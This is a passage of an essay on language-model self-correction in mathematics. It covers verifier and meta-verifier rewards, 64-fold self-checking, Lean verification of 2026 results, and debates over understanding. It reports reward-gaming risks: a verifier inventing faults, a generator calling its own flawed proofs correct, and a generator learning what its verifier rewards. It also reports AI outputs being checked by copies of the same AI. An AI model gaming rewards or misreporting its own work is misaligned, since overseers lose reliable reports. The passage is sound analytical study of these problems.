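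score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it invented every fault it listed. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on analyses that mathematicians had rated for quality, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

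The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier rated that quality, and the verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's ratings, so the figures may overstate the improvement.

Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and the researchers used this to reduce the need for human marking. They had the verifier analyse each new proof several times and kept a reported fault only if most of the meta-verifier's assessments confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human markers entirely. Song and colleagues had pointed out that stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to spot. The procedure also helped with this problem, because the hardest new proofs became training material for the verifier.

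The generator started from the verifier's weights. Yet when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. This looks like the blind spot that Tsui measured. If the generator retained what the verifier had learned, it probably didn't lack the knowledge to find the flaws, though learning to write proofs may have weakened its ability to judge them.

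To fix this, Shao and colleagues also rewarded the generator for assessing itself accurately:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis

The accuracy term uses the same formula as the verifier's score reward, and the meta-verification mark supplies the quality term. If we assume full marks for quality, the formula gives these rewards:

| Quality of the proof | Generator's own verdict | Reward |
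|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Correct | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

The model gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it, and a higher reward still for repairing it. Unlike SCoRe's bonus for improvement between two attempts, this reward gives the model no reason to begin with a bad proof.

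### Sixty-four readings of every proof

For the hardest problems, the finished generator writes, analyses and revises proofs on its own. It writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times, producing 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those in which it reported a fault. It writes a revised proof from each proof-analysis pair. The process repeats until a proof passes all 64 analyses, up to a maximum of 16 rounds.

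Requiring 64 approvals makes even weak detection useful. If one reading notices a certain flaw only 10% of the time, 64 independent readings will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. In the experiments by Stechly and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4's loop stopped at the first approval, so a single missed error was enough to end it. The 64-approval rule also works well only if false alarms are very rare. A correct proof that drew a false objection in 2% of readings would pass all 64 only about 27% of the time.

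However, readings by the same model are not fully independent. If the model cannot detect a flaw, it will miss it in all 64 readings.

Mathematicians marked the model's best proofs for problems from three contests. It solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs.

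These corrections are intrinsic, since the model had no answer key, proof checker or second model. They are the strongest evidence so far against Claim 3, at least for contest mathematics. They also count against Claim 2, because the model could often identify errors in proofs that it couldn't fix.

In an experiment that used less compute, the model revised each proof up to seven times, and the average score rose with the number of revisions. Unlike the contest results, these scores came from the team's own verifier, so part of the rise may only show that the generator had learned what this verifier rewards.

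### The same method on research problems

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, repeats a cycle of generating, verifying and correcting (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* credits Aletheia with solving six of the ten problems in the first First Proof test, which used research questions that mathematicians had solved but not yet released. We can't tell from that score alone how much the verifier contributed.

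The second First Proof test allows a rough comparison of a model with and without help from other models. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, built on the same ChatGPT model, solved six or seven. When it got stuck, it could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini. Paid expert graders counted a proof as correct if a journal would have accepted it with minor revisions, and some proofs were borderline.

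We would expect this difference if models from different companies have different blind spots. But it is only about two problems, and the council may have helped by supplying ideas as well as by finding errors. Using a council is also not self-correction in the strict sense, because other models did some of the judging. Howlett adds that the systems produced large amounts of worthless mathematics that people had to sort through. The systems' internal checks evidently let much of it pass.

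Models can also find errors people have missed. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five by hand. Some of the reports included counterexamples to published theorems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that a proof in one of Castillo-Ramirez's own papers misdescribed certain functions, a mistake the co-author had noticed a few months earlier.

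All five of the AI's error reports were correct, which is encouraging given how often LLaMA-2 complained about correct calculations. But five reports are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A checker whose complaints were right only 55% of the time would still get five in a row right about one time in 20. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many errors the AI missed in the other papers. A checker that misses some errors is still useful, because a mathematician can often confirm a specific objection in minutes, while checking every proof in a paper could take weeks.

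### What a proof checker contributes

When a model writes its proof in Lean, Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow and reports where the failure occurred. This handles detection and much of localisation, leaving the model to repair the proof. Success with Lean is therefore weaker evidence against Claim 3 than success without it.

In August 2026, Claude agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line Lean statement of the theorem, and the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements, and proved them. Cook notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its 166-page Navier-Stokes proof in Lean, and roughly estimates that such a job would take 132,800 hours by hand.

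The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how hard it can be to separate a model's own checking from checking by Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. A search that long almost certainly included some errors, but the paper's provenance statement doesn't count how many the model noticed by itself or how many Lean exposed. The result shows that the whole process can correct errors, but without those counts we can't tell which part corrected them.

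OpenAI's 722 October papers offer a better comparison, because only about 45% of them came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that OpenAI had retracted three papers by mid-November because of a sign error. All three were among the roughly 400 without Lean code. They make up less than 1% of that group, though this counts only errors that somebody has found. The models missed the sign error in whatever checking they did, but Lean would reject a step that depended on it. Sign errors were also among those that Fronsdal's model most often missed.

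Xena also warns against treating Lean as infallible. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let it accept an invalid proof, and people need to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

Other discrepancies were found only by comparing the formal theorem with the written one. OpenAI's paper on 3-SAT gives a running time of 2^O(n log log n/√log n), but its Lean code proves a slightly slower one, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the formal statement and found it correct for this weaker bound, which still refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

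Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes another gap. Both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an outside volunteer, pointed this out on the day of the announcement, and by 6 November had reported that formal checks written by Claude agents closed the gap.

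At Anthropic, other instances of the same models compared the Lean proof with the printed paper. Brilliant's objection about shared blind spots applies directly to that comparison.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten August results and found no confirmed error in any principal result. One early assessment had alleged an error in a formula about the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar that meant "not", which turned failure into success. The reviewers withdrew the objection after they looked at the original. In an earlier case, though, OpenAI considered one of its First Proof attempts likely to be correct until outside experts found a problem with it.

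### Valid steps, faithful statements and significance

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) organises such cases into three layers of checking. The first is whether every step of a formal proof is valid, and this is the only layer that Lean settles. The second is whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, and the third is whether the result is new and important.

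A case from before language models shows how a formal statement can go wrong. The Flyspeck project formally proved the Kepler conjecture, which gives the greatest density at which equal spheres can fill space. One statement in the written argument behind it bounded the density inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r

The intended claim needed a single constant c that works for every arrangement of spheres, but the statement let c depend on the arrangement. A computer would accept a valid proof of either version.

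Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people would have to read to check the statements of OpenAI's August results. The Lean proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much as the statements, which took up 55.6 kilobytes. But the statements introduced 218 definitions instead of relying on Lean's standard library, so a reader would also have to confirm that each definition had its usual meaning. OpenAI's records listed the review status as "agent-reviewed".

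A person has to read little of the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to confirm the result. The final statement is one line about whole numbers, and if Lean accepts the whole proof, a badly worded intermediate statement can't make the theorem false. A theorem about computing time is harder to confirm because the reader also has to check the definition of a computer.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can certify that a formal statement is faithful to the original question. A mechanical comparison needs two formal objects, so someone would first have to translate the question into formal language. That translation would also have to be checked for faithfulness, and so on until someone made an informal judgement. They conclude that a human must make that judgement.

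The argument shows that the chain has to end in a judgement, but not that only a person can make it. A language model can also read a question in English and compare it with a formal statement. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a system that does this in two ways. One agent translates the Lean code back into English without seeing the original question, and another compares the two English versions. The system also compares the code directly with the question, after removing any comments that might mislead the judge. These verdicts can be wrong, as a person's can. When the same model wrote the formal statement, the comparison is a form of self-correction that Lean can't perform.

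A formal proof may also fail to support the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof on Navier-Stokes does not correspond to its written one. An AI translating an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the formal theorem is stated faithfully, Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written reasoning is right. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. That result concerns all possible texts, and it doesn't show that a model will misread a particular theorem or that people would do better.

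### Research with no reliable check

In much research, no proof checker or answer key exists, and the researcher has to judge how good the result is. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies of this kind of work. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but fell short on the research.

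Weak research is only indirect evidence about self-correction, because an agent may fail to answer a question well and still detect its failure. A more direct test would compare each agent's assessment of its work with the authors' grades.

Models can also doubt their own work too much. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude at first expressed doubt about its own correct mathematical finding and completed the result only after some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests that Claude had learned from its training text how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, the doubt came from a general expectation rather than from examining the argument.

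### Solving problems and understanding them

AI's success at proving theorems has started a dispute about what proof is for. On 11 September 2026, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching.

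The declaration is mainly about what mathematicians understand, so it is not direct evidence about what the models understand. But if a solution can now appear without the insight that used to accompany it, a correct proof is weaker evidence of understanding than it was when only people wrote proofs. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports a related point from the mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

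Others doubt that solving and understanding can be clearly ranked. Gowers replies in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians want to understand things in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand things, and neither attitude is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, the original proof classifying the finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

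Benjamin Friedman's account of understanding is closer to self-correction. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. Experienced mathematicians play both parts, and they sharpen their intuitions by trying to refute them. For instance, trying and failing to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points helps you see why it can't. Friedman regards Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic but an unsatisfying substitute for a human one, because a person who just trusts its certificate has learned nothing from the objections.

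DeepSeekMath-V2 also acts as both prover and sceptic, and the sceptic gives reasons in ordinary language that the prover uses to revise. These reasons provide more information than Lean's verdict. Whether this amounts to understanding depends partly on the test. A model that writes a valid proof of an open problem has given a reason for each step, and it can't have copied the whole proof from its training data. This meets one practical test of understanding, explaining why a step follows, but it is little evidence that the model would pass others, such as recognising when two differently worded proofs use the same idea.

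Claim 3 does not depend on how this dispute ends, because a model that reliably finds and repairs its own errors in contest proofs has whatever understanding that task requires. The dispute matters more for Claim 2. If the models understand the mathematics deeply, their success is compatible with the idea that checking takes deep understanding, but if they don't, checking takes less understanding than Fronsdal supposed.

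Gowers's group at Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models have now proved such theorems without the group's insights. This gives some support to the view that a system can find proofs, and presumably reject many bad ones on the way, without the kind of understanding the group was trying to build in. The models may still have a different kind of understanding that we could not detect from their proofs alone.
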